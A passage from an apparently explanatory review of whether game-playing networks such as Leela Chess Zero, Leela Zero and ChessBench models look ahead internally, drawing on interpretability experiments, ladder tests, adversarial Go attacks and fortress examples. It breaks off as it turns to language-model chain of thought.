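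The loss of precision could mean that a single pass can't do the planner's more exact calculations, but it could also come from the labels. The planner chooses from a random set of proposals, so it can give different answers to the same problem, and a network trained on those answers may learn a compromise between them. These researchers also distilled the planner only once, whereas expert iteration would have used the new policy to improve the planner. The figures are provisional, since the researchers write in their conclusion that some results "remain to be inserted".

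Saha, Hong and colleagues (2026) did repeat the cycle in *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions*. Their robot packs objects onto a shelf or stacks them, and an early placement can leave no room for later objects. In training, MCTS tried sequences of placements in a physics simulator. The researchers then trained a policy to propose placements and a value network to predict whether each would lead to success, and used both to guide the next round of search.

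After training, the robot no longer uses the simulator or the tree search. The program samples several placements from the policy and carries out the one that the value network scores highest, so the robot does not rely on the raw policy alone. This is one-step selection with an action-value network, which the ChessBench models also use.

On 15 shelf-packing problems that were not in the training set, the policy alone solved 13.3 percent before distillation and 46.7 percent after the final round. The success rate was 80 percent when the value network chose among the policy's proposals. These percentages are rough because the test set was so small, but much of the final performance seems to depend on having a separate network compare the proposals.

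Saha and colleagues also changed the planner used in training while keeping the method of choosing placements afterwards the same. This isolates the effect of the training search:

| Planner used in training | Successful training plans found | Shelf-packing success on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, which keeps the 16 best partial plans | 4 | 6.7% |
| MPPI, which samples whole sequences and favours the best | 12 | 13.3% |
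| MCTS with a fixed number of candidates per position | 133 | 0% |
| Full method, which adds candidates at promising positions | 463 | 80% |

The full method found the most plans, so some of its advantage may come from more data. But quantity can't be the whole explanation, because MCTS with fixed candidates found far more plans than beam search or MPPI and still solved no new shelf-packing problems. Saha and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, since adding new candidates during the search exposes the policy to a wider range of workable placements.

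On a separate packing task, the distilled system solved 85.9 percent of trials, which was comparable to other methods that still plan at test time. On a real robot, it completed two of three shelf-packing trials and one of three table-clearing trials, while the original policy, before distillation, completed none.

In one of the stacking problems, the robot had to place a pink mug first because the mug would later support a blue object. MCTS found this by trying the later placements, and gave the mug a value of 0.99, compared with 0.75 for the alternatives. A network trained on that result could learn that objects shaped like the mug are good to place early, or it could represent the blue object resting on the mug and choose the mug for that reason. Both would produce the same first move, so neither the success rates nor the Hex trade-off can show which the network does.

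## What is found inside networks trained on search results

Researchers have to examine a network's internal activity to distinguish look-ahead from learned heuristics. Most work of this kind has used Leela's policy network, which is a clear case of distilled search. Jenner and colleagues note that the version they studied never ran its own search in training but learned by imitating the MCTS results of an earlier network.

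Leela's design also makes it easier to study. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square, and every layer updates them. The final score of a move depends only on the numbers at its starting and landing squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about a future move at that move's starting and landing squares.

### Choosing positions where look-ahead should matter

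Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move. They ran every puzzle through Leela, which has 109 million parameters, and through a much weaker network with 390,000. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's winning moves a probability of at least 50 percent and the weak network gave none of them more than 10 percent. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 percent, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles passed.

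The results therefore apply to hard positions with an obvious reply, and most of these are sacrifices. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player just moved to, compared with 47 percent before selection. The effects below were weaker in the remaining puzzles.

### Evidence that Leela uses future moves

The first experiment used activation patching, which copies the activity for one square from a run on a slightly altered board into a run on the original. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues chose an alteration, such as an extra pawn, that made the winning move no longer Leela's choice but hardly changed the weak network's output. They chose such alterations because a crude heuristic probably wouldn't detect them either. They then patched one square at one layer at a time. If the winning move's probability fell, that square held information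 the network needed.

In the knight-to-g6 puzzle, the most important square in the early layers was h6, the altered square. In the middle layers it was h4, where the rook will deliver checkmate, and in the late layers it was g6, where the knight lands. The same pattern held on average across the puzzles. Patching the square of the player's follow-up move at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching the most important of the 61 unrelated squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 percent to 37 percent.

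This alone doesn't prove look-ahead. The rook can already move to h4, so the network might store information there as part of a heuristic about the present board. Jenner and colleagues therefore also tested how information moves between squares.

In a chess transformer, information moves between squares through attention heads. Each head assigns a weight to every pair of squares, 4,096 in all, which determines how much information one square receives from the other. In attention ablation, researchers set chosen weights to zero and measure the effect on the output. One head, L12H12, often carried information from the square of a follow-up move to the square of the immediate move, such as from h4 to g6. Setting the one weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent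 to 18 percent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads had weights that matched how a particular piece moves. Jenner and colleagues found 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among the network's 360. For example, when the follow-up move in a puzzle was a rook move to h4, they blocked information leaving h4 through the rook heads, except to the rook's current square. The network could still represent the move to h4, but it lost one way to compute what a rook there would attack. In puzzles that continued beyond the follow-up move, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

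This is probably the best evidence against the heuristics-only hypothesis, because the effect depends on what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached. Jenner and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole mechanism, and the piece heads probably have simpler uses as well.

Finally, they trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact from a network's activity. Given the square where the immediate move lands, the probe predicted the square where the follow-up move would land. On puzzles left out of its training, it was right 92 percent of the time when it used the activity after layer 12.

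The network's activity also contains the board position, so a probe might work out the follow-up move itself. As a control, Jenner and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights, and it reached only 15 percent accuracy. The follow-up move is therefore much easier to read from the trained network. A better control would be a trained network with good chess heuristics and no look-ahead, but it is hard to see how to obtain one. A probe can also read information that the network never uses, so the 92 percent accuracy has to be considered together with the patching and ablation results.

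Patching the square of the opponent's reply had little effect, and this remains unexplained. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's move any worse.

### How far ahead, and along how many lines

Cruz extended the tests to longer puzzles and found traces of look-ahead up to the seventh move. That count includes the opponent's moves, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. Patching the square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. Patching the square of the seventh had a small effect, and a probe for that move did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. The evidence for look-ahead is therefore stronger at the fifth move than at the seventh.

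How strongly Leela responded depended on where the moves landed. Suppose the player moves to square A, the opponent replies, and the player then moves to square C. Patching C had the largest effect when the opponent's reply landed on A, usually capturing the piece there. The effect was smaller when the reply landed on another square, and smallest when it landed on C.

Cruz found the same ordering for the third and fifth moves, and to some extent for the seventh. The network therefore seems to apply one mechanism at several distances rather than having memorized each combination separately. But the mechanism varies across positions. L12H12 mattered most in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in the others. In some types of puzzle, no single head had a strong effect.

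Probes could also decode the opponent's moves, even though patching those squares had no strong direct effect. The network may use this information in a way that patching one square at a time can't detect. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether Leela is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

He also looked for signs that Leela considers more than one line. From about four million puzzles, he selected 609 in which Leela gave at least 30 percent probability to each of two first moves and strongly predicted how play would continue after each. Patching the landing square of one first move made the other first move more likely, and patching the square of the follow-up move in the same line often did too. Leela was therefore using information about future moves in both lines.

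That does not amount to a comparison, because probabilities must add up to one, so lowering one move's probability raises the others. Suppose Leela gives move A 50 percent, move B 40 percent and all other moves 10 percent. If patching lowers B's logit by 1 and changes no other logit, B's weight falls from 0.40 to about 0.15. Dividing by the new total of about 0.747 raises A's probability to 67 percent, a gain of 17 points, although the network computed nothing new about A.

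Cruz's ablations also suggest that L12H12 handles the two lines independently, carrying information from each line's follow-up move back to that line's first move. The network may compare the two lines only at the output, where the move with the highest logit is chosen. Every policy network makes that final comparison, including one built entirely from heuristics. It would be part of a selection loop only if the logits came from scoring the predicted results of the moves.

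### What Leela would play after each layer

Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens to find out which move the network rates highest after each layer. They ran the network up to a chosen layer, numbered from 0 to 14, removed what the later layers would have added, and used the network's normal output stage to turn the result into move probabilities. They then played these partial networks against one another, always using the most probable move.

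| Last layer used | Elo | Last layer used | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (input only) | 351 | 7 | 1028 |
| 0 | 609 | 8 | 1030 |
| 1 | 655 | 9 | 1055 |
| 2 | 730 | 10 | 1082 |
| 3 | 832 | 11 | 1117 |
| 4 | 908 | 12 | 1356 |
| 5 | 993 | 13 | 1670 |
| 6 | 997 | 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Layers 6 to 11 add 124 points in total, while the last three layers add 1,151. The rise begins at layer 12, where L12H12 carries information about the follow-up move back to the immediate one. Look-ahead could explain part of the rise, but these layers also change the network's preferences in other ways. The lens may also understate what the earlier layers contain, because the output stage was trained to read only the final layer.

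In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3. After layers 9 and 10, the network's top move was a queen check that loses the queen, with probabilities of 49 and 47 percent. After layer 12, it was a rook move, with 52 percent. The knight sacrifice then became the top move and finished with 88 percent.

Sandmann and colleagues interpret the sequence as a series of increasingly complex chess heuristics. It also looks like a search that tries candidate moves and rejects them, but supporting that interpretation would require evidence that the queen check lost probability because the network had represented the capture of the queen.

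### When the final layers override the solution

In other puzzles, the winning move ranks first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them, selected in nearly the same way as Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, and 23,601 that Leela solved. They also required Leela to find the rest of the winning line once the earlier moves had been played. The same pattern appears in several other Leela networks.

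One such puzzle is a checkmate in two. Black can give up the queen on b1 and then mate with a rook on a1. After layer 13, the queen sacrifice has a probability of 57 percent. In the final output, its probability is 36.0 percent, slightly below the 36.1 percent for a quiet pawn move.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles to see whether a failure of look-ahead could explain the forgetting. Patching gave the same pattern as before. By their criterion, they found look-ahead in 86 percent of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test. Probes identified the follow-up move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles.

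They also tested whether the middle-layer solution depended on look-ahead, using 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the winning move was still the favourite after layer 13. Setting the one relevant weight in attention head L12H12 to zero removed the winning move from first place in 29.9 percent of the puzzles, while setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero did so in 9.8 percent. Also removing the corresponding weight in a second head raised the figure to 44.4 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for a matched control.

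These figures are lower bounds, since information about the follow-up move can take other routes. But they don't rule out that heuristics produced the solution in some of the puzzles. The claim that look-ahead found the answer and later layers discarded it is therefore well supported for a large minority of the cases tested and less certain for the rest.

### A learned preference for safe play

In 87 percent of the puzzles with a forgotten move, the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68 percent the network plays a quiet move instead. In 63 percent, the right move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step, so that layer's final processing step must displace it.

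Sandmann and colleagues suspected a general preference for safety. They measured it using the handwritten evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine, which score features such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much the favoured moves would change each score on average. The early and middle layers tended to favour attack, while the late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

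They then weakened this preference directly, using a method called steering. They calculated which direction in the network's activity makes the final policy give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activity the opposite way after layer 13. On the 10,000 puzzles from the ChessBench study, the steered network solved 519 that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved, which raised the success rate from 88.6 to 92.5 percent. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

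Sandmann and colleagues had used those 10,000 puzzles to choose the strength of the push, so they tested the same strength on the forgotten puzzles they had not used. It recovered 71.7 percent of them.

The preference for safety is therefore very likely a major cause of the override. But steering also solved 34 percent of the ChessBench puzzles in which the right move had not been the favourite at any layer, so it does more than reveal finished answers. Tactical puzzles reward aggression, so a push toward attack should help even where no hidden solution exists. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether steering merely favoured captures, checks and sacrifices. Three of their four safety measures worked better than their link to such moves would predict, so favouring those moves can't be the whole effect.

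### Whether the training target was at fault

Leela's policy learns to predict the search's visit counts, so it may have learned the safe move from searches that gave that move the most visits. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running Leela's training search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings used to generate the network's data. On average, the search put 93.1 percent of its visits on the winning move, and that move had the most visits in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. Labels from this search would therefore have trained the network to play the winning move.

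The final layer is still usually helpful. On solved puzzles, the full network's probabilities were closer to the search's label than those read after layer 13 in about 93 percent of cases. On forgotten puzzles, the layer-13 probabilities were closer in 77.5 percent of cases. Sandmann and colleagues think that the forgotten positions most likely never came up in training, and that the network applied a usually helpful preference to positions where it does harm.

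The fault is therefore in how the network generalized. This is slightly uncertain because the test used the finished network to guide the search, while the training labels came from searches guided by earlier networks, which may have missed some of the solutions. The experiment also doesn't show whether a larger network, or more examples of such sacrifices, would remove the problem.

An external search can undo the override, but it has to search many positions to do so reliably. Leela plays the right first move in 54 percent of forgotten puzzles when it searches 8 positions, 92 percent when it searches 128, and 98 percent when it searches 800. If the search takes its policy from layer 13 instead, Leela plays the right first move in 75 percent with only 8 positions.

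### What the value estimates suggest about internal selection

Leela's network also estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, using the same fifteen layers as the policy. In the queen-sacrifice puzzle, it gives Black a 99.3 percent chance of winning after the sacrifice and 0.2 percent after the pawn move. The policy rated the two moves almost equally, whereas a selection loop that predicted both positions and scored them this accurately would have rated the sacrifice far higher.

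Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97 percent of forgotten puzzles, the network rates the player's chance of winning higher after the right move than after the move it chose. But it produces these ratings only when someone plays each move on the board and runs the network again.

The estimates for the original positions point the same way. If the network compared its moves internally and took the best, its estimate before moving should be close to its estimate after the best move. Sandmann and colleagues compared the direct estimate with an average over all legal moves, in which each move counts according to its probability under the policy:

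| Puzzles | Chance of winning, estimated before moving | Average over the policy's moves | After the winning move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 23.0% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 70.4% | 88.6% |

In both sets, the direct estimate is closer to the average than to the value after the winning move. Sandmann and colleagues use the comparison to check that the network's two outputs agree. The result is also evidence against an internal loop that finds the best move and outputs its value.

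This result doesn't rule out a cruder loop in which the network compares moves by a rough internal score, less accurate than its value output, or makes the comparison only for the policy. The direct estimates also lean towards a draw in both sets of puzzles, which lowers the estimated chance of winning for reasons that may be unrelated to how the network selects moves.

### Sokoban agents that learned to plan without search labels

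Bush, Chung and colleagues, and a team led by Taufeeque, have studied networks that learned to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from reward alone, without imitating a search. Both groups used the recurrent design that Guez, Mirza and colleagues had introduced. These networks pass their activity through the same layers several times before each move and carry it over to the next move, so they can revise a plan as they go.

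Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two things for every square from the agent's activity: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions trace a route for each box. The routes became more complete as the agent computed for more rounds, and the agent replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers wrote a different route into the agent's activity, the agent tended to follow it. The researchers compare the process to a search that works from the boxes and the targets at the same time.

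In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced part of this process to the network's weights. Some groups of units store the direction in which a box will be pushed from each square. The weights between them extend a route one step at a time, and so contain part of the rules for how boxes move. Where a route meets an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and erases its last few steps, which allows another route to replace it.

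This is closer to a selection loop than anything yet found in Leela. The network extends a plan using something like a model of the game, and if the plan fails, the network replaces it with another. The strength of activity along a route also works somewhat like a score, since it helps determine which route survives. But this score applies to pieces of a route for individual boxes, and no study has found a single estimate of how the whole level will turn out. Sokoban is also a single-player game, so the network never has to account for an opponent's best reply.

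The Sokoban results show that a network can learn to plan internally without search labels. They can't establish whether such labels make internal planning more or less likely, because the agents also play a different game from Leela and have a different architecture. Recurrence could easily be the more important difference, because a recurrent network has to learn how to extend a plan only once.

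### Which hypothesis the evidence supports

The evidence differs a great deal between the three abilities that a full selection loop requires:

| Ability | Leela's policy network | Recurrent Sokoban agents |
|---|---|---|
| Represents future moves and uses them | Shown, in many tactical puzzles | Shown |
| Compares alternatives | Represents two lines at once in some puzzles; no comparison before the output shown | Shown in part: one route can displace another |
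| Chooses by a score of predicted results | Not shown; value estimates count against an accurate version | Shown in part: activity strength affects which route survives |

The hypothesis that Leela uses only heuristics fits badly with the piece-head and single-weight ablations. The partial look-ahead hypothesis fits best, though heuristics can still overrule the look-ahead. All three studies selected difficult puzzles, so it is unknown how often Leela uses look-ahead in ordinary positions.

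The studies also used puzzles in which the opponent's reply was nearly forced, so following a single line was enough to solve them. A network with a full selection loop would therefore have looked much the same in these studies as one that follows a single line.

### An experiment that would show a selection loop

A better test would use positions where the player has two serious candidate moves and the opponent has two good replies to at least one of them. Researchers would first look for a pattern of activity that works as a score for every candidate, including the rejected ones. A probe trained to read this score in positions decided by captures should also work in positions decided by checkmate.

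Researchers would then raise a rejected move's score, keep the predicted positions the same, and check whether the network plays the move. They would have to make the change before the final logits, because raising a logit makes any policy network play the corresponding move.

The score must also depend on the predicted result. To test this, researchers could patch only the representation of the future position, using activity from a board where an extra defender stops the checkmate. The move's score should fall, and then its probability. If they hold the score fixed while making the same patch, the probability should not change. This would distinguish a loop from a network in which a future checkmate directly raises the probability of a move, through a link like the one in L12H12.

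Changing the value of one of the opponent's replies allows a more exact test. Suppose that move A has a value of 0.8 for the player after reply X and 0.7 after reply Y, and that move B has a value of 0. A proper search scores A by the reply that is worst for the player, which gives 0.7, so it plays A. If the researchers change the board so that Y gives −0.5 and X still gives 0.8, the search's score for A drops to −0.5 and it switches to B. A network that averaged the two replies would lower its score for A from 0.75 to 0.15 and still play A.

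The last requirement is repetition. In a loop, the result of one comparison affects what the network examines next. If researchers lower the leading candidate's score halfway through the computation, the network should start extending the rival candidate's line, and the later moves in that line should become easier to read in the following layers. Leela has only a few layers in which this could happen. A recurrent agent can run for extra rounds, so researchers could repeat the intervention to see whether the agent turns to another plan each time.

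## Positions where policies without search fail

A lack of lookahead is only one possible reason that a policy plays a bad move a search would have avoided. The network's input may also omit a fact that decides the position, or its training may have included too few positions of that kind. More search can't supply a missing fact, and it often fails to correct a network that misjudges unfamiliar positions.

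### Ladders: long chains of forced moves

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. A group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty. The opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty.

A ladder begins when the attacker reduces a stone to one liberty. The defender extends the stone, which gives it two liberties, and the attacker fills one, so the defender has to extend again. The stones form a diagonal staircase across the board. At the edge, the defender runs out of liberties and loses the whole chain. But if one of the defender's stones already stands on the path, the chain connects to it and escapes. This stone, called a ladder breaker, can be a dozen points away from where the ladder starts.

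Following a ladder across the whole board can take about 60 moves, according to xela in the Go forum thread *How LZ reads out ladders*. There is almost no branching, so a search only has to follow one line, but a very long one.

AlphaGo Zero, whose network received only the positions of the stones, learned ladders "much later in training", which surprised Silver and colleagues because human beginners learn them early.

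A network could judge a ladder by following the diagonal to the first stone and checking whose stone it is, without playing out 60 moves internally. This heuristic uses only the present board, so a network that judges simple ladders correctly may not be looking ahead at all.

### What Leela Zero's network does with a ladder

Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, investigated this in Leela Zero (not Leela Chess Zero), an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero. She studied the network of the strongest version, which has 40 blocks of layers, without search. She built 50 pairs of boards with the attacker to move, and only one board in each pair had a ladder breaker. The policy gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7 percent without a breaker and 3.4 percent with one, averaged on a log scale.

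Each block of the network stores 256 numbers, called channels, for every point on the board. Du patched activity from the boards with a breaker into the boards without one. Patching only channel 118 in the first five blocks produced 79.9 percent of the full change in log probability, enough to lower the probability of the ladder move from 39.7 to about 6 percent. Patching the next most important channel produced 15.7 percent of the full change.

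Information can travel at most two points in each direction per block, so it needs at least nine blocks to cross the board. In Du's example, the ladder breaker was close enough for its effect to reach the ladder move after about four blocks. Channel 118 already differed sharply between the two boards by then, so the network was evaluating the ladder almost as early as its structure allows.

Channel 118 seems to respond to stones along a diagonal rather than follow the ladder's moves, with other parts of the network determining whether those stones affect the policy. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that no ladder existed, the policy changed completely but the channel's activity stayed nearly the same. The channel covers only one of the four directions a ladder can run. Two of Du's collaborators found what appear to be similar features for the other three, so the network probably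 learned much the same rule separately for each direction.

The network judged ladders much less accurately when the staircase on the board was shorter or longer than in the main tests. A longer staircase has fewer moves left to play, so a network that simulated the moves should do better on it. Du attributes the errors to players rarely playing ladders out, which makes long ones very rare in the training games. Poor coverage in training explains these errors better than missing lookahead does.

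KataGo, a stronger open-source program, avoids most of the problem because ordinary code works out the ladders and gives the network the results as input, including which moves would catch the opponent in a ladder. Du cites an estimate that KataGo's policy alone played at the level of a top-100 European player in 2022, but this policy is not entirely without lookahead, because a small search for ladders runs before the network does.

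### When more search keeps the mistake

The policy and value network that guide search can cause it to fail at ladders, even though search should be good at them. Xela, a strong amateur player, tested seven Leela Zero networks on one ladder that works and one that fails, from both the attacker's side and the defender's. Each test used a search of 2,000 positions.

| Network number | Blocks | Ladder that works | Ladder that fails |
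|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | wrong | right |
| 57 and 91 | 5 and 6 | right | right |
| 116, 157 and 173 | 10, 15 and 20 | right | wrong |
| 258 | 40 | right | right |

The middle-sized networks did worse on the failing ladder than the smallest ones. Their search followed the first few steps and stopped before reaching the breaker. Xela attributes this to their policies having become confident enough to cut the search short but not accurate enough to give the right answer. The largest network gave the right answer without following the ladder.

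These tests cover very few positions. The later networks had also trained for longer, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. Another forum member pointed out that the largest network might simply have learned that ladders from the lower left fail when Black has stones in the upper right. He suggested moving those stones one point at a time to see whether the network's answer changes at exactly the right place.

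Network 45 still chose a wrong move in the corner after a million simulations. The search gave 967,909 of them to that move and 13,831 to the correct ladder move, which it still rated slightly lower. It had reached a position with most of the ladder already on the board, but didn't return to that line because the value network estimated the attacker's chance of winning there at only 47 percent.

One move before the end of a successful ladder, the value network of Network 91 still gave the defender a 69 percent chance of winning. After the attacker's last move, it gave the attacker 100 percent. Only one move of lookahead was missing, and four simulations were enough to cut the defender's estimated chance to 17 percent.

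A newer network, number 266, made a mistake that search hardly corrected. In the thread that xela started, Dave Sigaty had Black answer a working ladder by placing a breaker on the far side of the board. White had to deal with the threatened escape, but Leela Zero's top choice was a reply next to the new stone. Sigaty let the search run for 1.3 million simulations, and only three of them included the escape. When he played the escape himself, White's estimated chances fell within 2,000 simulations.

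The selection formula for MCTS explains how this can happen, because a move's exploration bonus is proportional to its probability under the policy. Suppose c_puct is 1, the policy gives the escape a probability of 0.0001, and the search has tried it three times. After 1.3 million simulations, whose square root is about 1,140, the bonus is

0.0001 × 1,140 / 4 ≈ 0.03.

If the move's estimated value after its first three visits was more than 0.03 below its rivals', on a scale from −1 to +1, the search would still ignore it. These figures are invented, but they show how a policy can cause a very long search to miss a move.

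KataGo handled the same position within 252 simulations, using a network of only 15 blocks. It used three of those simulations to refute the reply that Leela Zero preferred. The ladder inputs are probably the reason, though the two programs also differ in other ways. The thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness* discusses a different fix that works only for ladders at or near the position where the search begins. KataGo computes its ladder inputs for every position its network evaluates, so they also help deep in the search.

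### Repetition and drifting between wins

The ChessBench models have two weaknesses that appear only over several moves. The first is that they can't detect when a move would draw the game by repeating a position for the third time, because their input contains the current board and some move counters but no earlier positions.

Ruoss and colleagues added a check outside the model. If a move would complete the third repetition, the check sets the move's estimated chance of winning to 50 percent. The model then avoids the move when it is winning, and can choose it to draw when it is losing. The check covers only the next move, so an opponent can still force a repetition over several moves.

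Policies without search mishandle repetition mainly because their input doesn't show which positions have already occurred. A search that started from the same input would lack this information too. Preventing a forced repetition requires both the history and some lookahead.

The second weakness appears when a model is winning easily. Ruoss and colleagues labelled every move that leads to a forced checkmate as 100 percent, whether the mate was three moves away or thirty. The highest of the models' 128 value bands also covers everything above about 99.2 percent. A model can therefore score several winning moves almost identically.

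In one game, the 9M model could have forced checkmate in three moves with a knight check on h6. It gave check on d6 instead, which still forced mate, but in five moves. The model has no memory of its previous choice, so it might follow a different plan on the next move. If it keeps switching plans, the game goes on and the risk of a mistake grows.

Ruoss and colleagues point out that without search, a model that considers only the current position isn't guaranteed to stick to a plan. They therefore let Stockfish choose among the model's top five moves when the model gives all five a win probability above 99 percent.

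This seems too strong as a general claim about policies. Every position with a forced mate is a definite distance from mate, and a policy that always reduced that distance would finish the game without memory or search. The ChessBench labels omitted this distance, which explains the drifting at least as well as the lack of lookahead does.

A policy can also carry out a plan one position at a time. Monroe and Chalmers tested their 243-million-parameter transformer on a famous game in which Nigel Short marched his king up a crowded board to help deliver checkmate. The network chose the right move at all four steps. It had trained on Leela's self-play games, so it is unlikely to have memorized this one.

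### Tactical errors that one reply exposes

Ruoss and colleagues asked chess players of National Master level and above to review their model's games. The reviewers described an aggressive, optimistic style, with frequent sacrifices that were difficult to answer even when unsound. This style worked well against humans, but in most of the model's losses to bots, a single tactical blunder decided the game.

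In one such game, the model's bishop captured a pawn on h3. White then advanced a pawn from g3 to g4, which blocked the bishop's retreat and opened a line for the white queen to attack it. White won the bishop on the next move. A search three moves deep, counting both sides' moves, would have found the loss.

In another game, the model, playing Black, took a knight with its rook and rated Black's position as better. Stockfish preferred White, and the reviewers' analysis agreed. After White replied, the model also rated White as better at its next move. The information was available from the start, and the model judged the later position correctly, so a lack of lookahead is the most likely explanation.

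Some tactical errors have another cause, since Leela's final layers sometimes override a winning move that earlier layers had ranked first. Better training data can also make a network much better at tactics, so it is hard to tell whether a network fails because it lacks lookahead or because its training data covered too few kinds of positions. The ChessBench training set normally contains each position only once. When Ruoss and colleagues instead trained a small model on positions in proportion to their frequency in real games, its puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3 to 49.9 percent. They suspect the training data had become less varied, since common opening positions appeared many times.

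### Positions unlike the training data

A network's estimates can be meaningless for inputs that training never covered. The ChessBench action-value models learned values only for legal moves. When Ruoss and colleagues tested such a model without restricting it to legal moves, it picked a legal move in only 0.5 percent of ordinary test positions. A model trained to predict Stockfish's best move did so in 99.5 percent. The program offers the action-value model only legal moves during games, so its estimates for illegal moves don't affect play.

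An opponent can use other gaps to win. Du describes an attack by Wang and colleagues (2022) on KataGo, a program that needs only a small amount of search to easily beat every human player. The attacker gets one of KataGo's large groups to form a ring. The network misjudges how many liberties the group has, and the attacker captures it before KataGo responds.

An expert Go player who read Du's post suggested that the error may concern eyes more than liberties. An eye is an empty point enclosed by a group. A group with two separate eyes is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. To count the eyes of a large group, a network has to combine information from different parts of the board, and it may do this by passing partial counts between neighbouring points.

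In a ring of stones, a partial count could travel all the way round and be added again, so that the network counts one eye as two. Groups with two or more eyes are almost always safe in the training games, whatever surrounds them. A network that made this mistake would therefore rate the ring as completely safe, even with strong enemy stones on every side. Overcounting liberties would have a less predictable effect, because the value of extra liberties depends on the surrounding stones.

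The reader considers this explanation more likely than not, but nobody has yet traced such a count inside a network. Some evidence supports it. The reader found the same misjudgements in four independently trained AlphaZero-type networks, and players had already found positions in which Leela Zero failed to recognize that a large group was one move from capture. The reader concludes that these networks count with many overlapping heuristics, which nearly always work but can fail in rare shapes.

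The best explanation for KataGo's failure on large ring-shaped groups is poor training coverage. These groups seldom occur in self-play, and nothing in training forces the network to count their liberties correctly. Missing information can't explain the failure, because the stones on the board determine every liberty and eye, and KataGo also receives liberty counts as an input. Search could still save such a group if it found the capture early enough.

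In practice, search doesn't reliably do so. Du cites the attack as an exception to the rule that a Go program becomes stronger the more it searches. Capturing a large group takes many moves, and a search that stops before the capture has to rely on the value network's estimate of whether the group is safe. If that estimate is wrong along every line, averaging more estimates won't correct the error. By the time the search reaches the capture, it may be too late to prevent it. The same weakness kept network 45 from finding the ladder move, but here an opponent exploits it deliberately.

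The attack also works to some extent against Leela Zero. Its success against a given program may depend more on the program's playing style than on how well it judges the ring. For example, a program that tries to win by as many points as possible may ignore more of the attacker's moves, giving the attacker extra time.

### Fortresses: where a network can judge better than search

A chess search can examine billions of moves and still misjudge a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break down even with a large material advantage. A search that counts material and finds no immediate loss will keep evaluating the position as winning for the stronger side. To find the draw by calculation alone, it would have to show that every attempt to make progress fails.

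Monroe and Chalmers give an example from a computer chess championship, where Leela was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress. At one point, only a king move to g7 would hold the draw. Their transformer gave that move a probability of 92.8 percent in a single pass, and put the chance of a draw at 76.3 percent. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and rated itself ahead by 7 points, and a lead of 3 points normally means a better than 99 percent chance of winning. Its rating stayed above 3 for more than 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw.

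In a second game, Leela trapped a white rook by advancing a pawn to b4. Stockfish searched hundreds of millions of positions, but its evaluation did not show that it was worse until several moves later. Leela's network gave the pawn move a probability of 37 percent, its highest for any move. The trap depends on a white pawn on b2, and when Monroe and Chalmers removed that pawn, the probability fell to 4.76 percent. The network's estimate of Black's winning chances also fell, from 40.3 to 17.1 percent, even though Black was now a pawn better off. So the network was responding to whether the trap worked, not just to the general shape of the position.

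Monroe and Chalmers selected these positions to illustrate the network's strengths, so the positions don't show how often a single pass beats a long search. The network's assessment of fortresses may also come partly from the searches in its training games and from how those games ended. Stockfish's error came from its evaluation as much as from its search. A search that used the transformer's evaluation could start from the assessment that the fortress holds. Leela was also searching, with a similar network, when it built the fortress.

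## Language models that answer without writing out their reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It runs its network once per token and reads each new token as input for the next run. A model that answers a question immediately has only a few runs to work out the answer. If it writes out its reasoning first (chain of thought), it can put intermediate results into the text and use them in later runs. The number of layers then no longer limits how many consecutive steps it can take.

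Engineers can train a language model on a search in two ways. In result distillation, the training text contains only the problem and the solution the search found, and the trained model is a policy like Leela's. In trace distillation, the text also records the search, including its dead ends, so the trained model searches in writing before it answers. Its selection loop spans hundreds or thousands of tokens, even if no single run of the network contains such a loop.

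### A small search written out

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example from Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Here the target is 10, and the player must use 2, 3 and 5 once each. A depth-first search, which follows one line to its end before trying another, proceeds like this:

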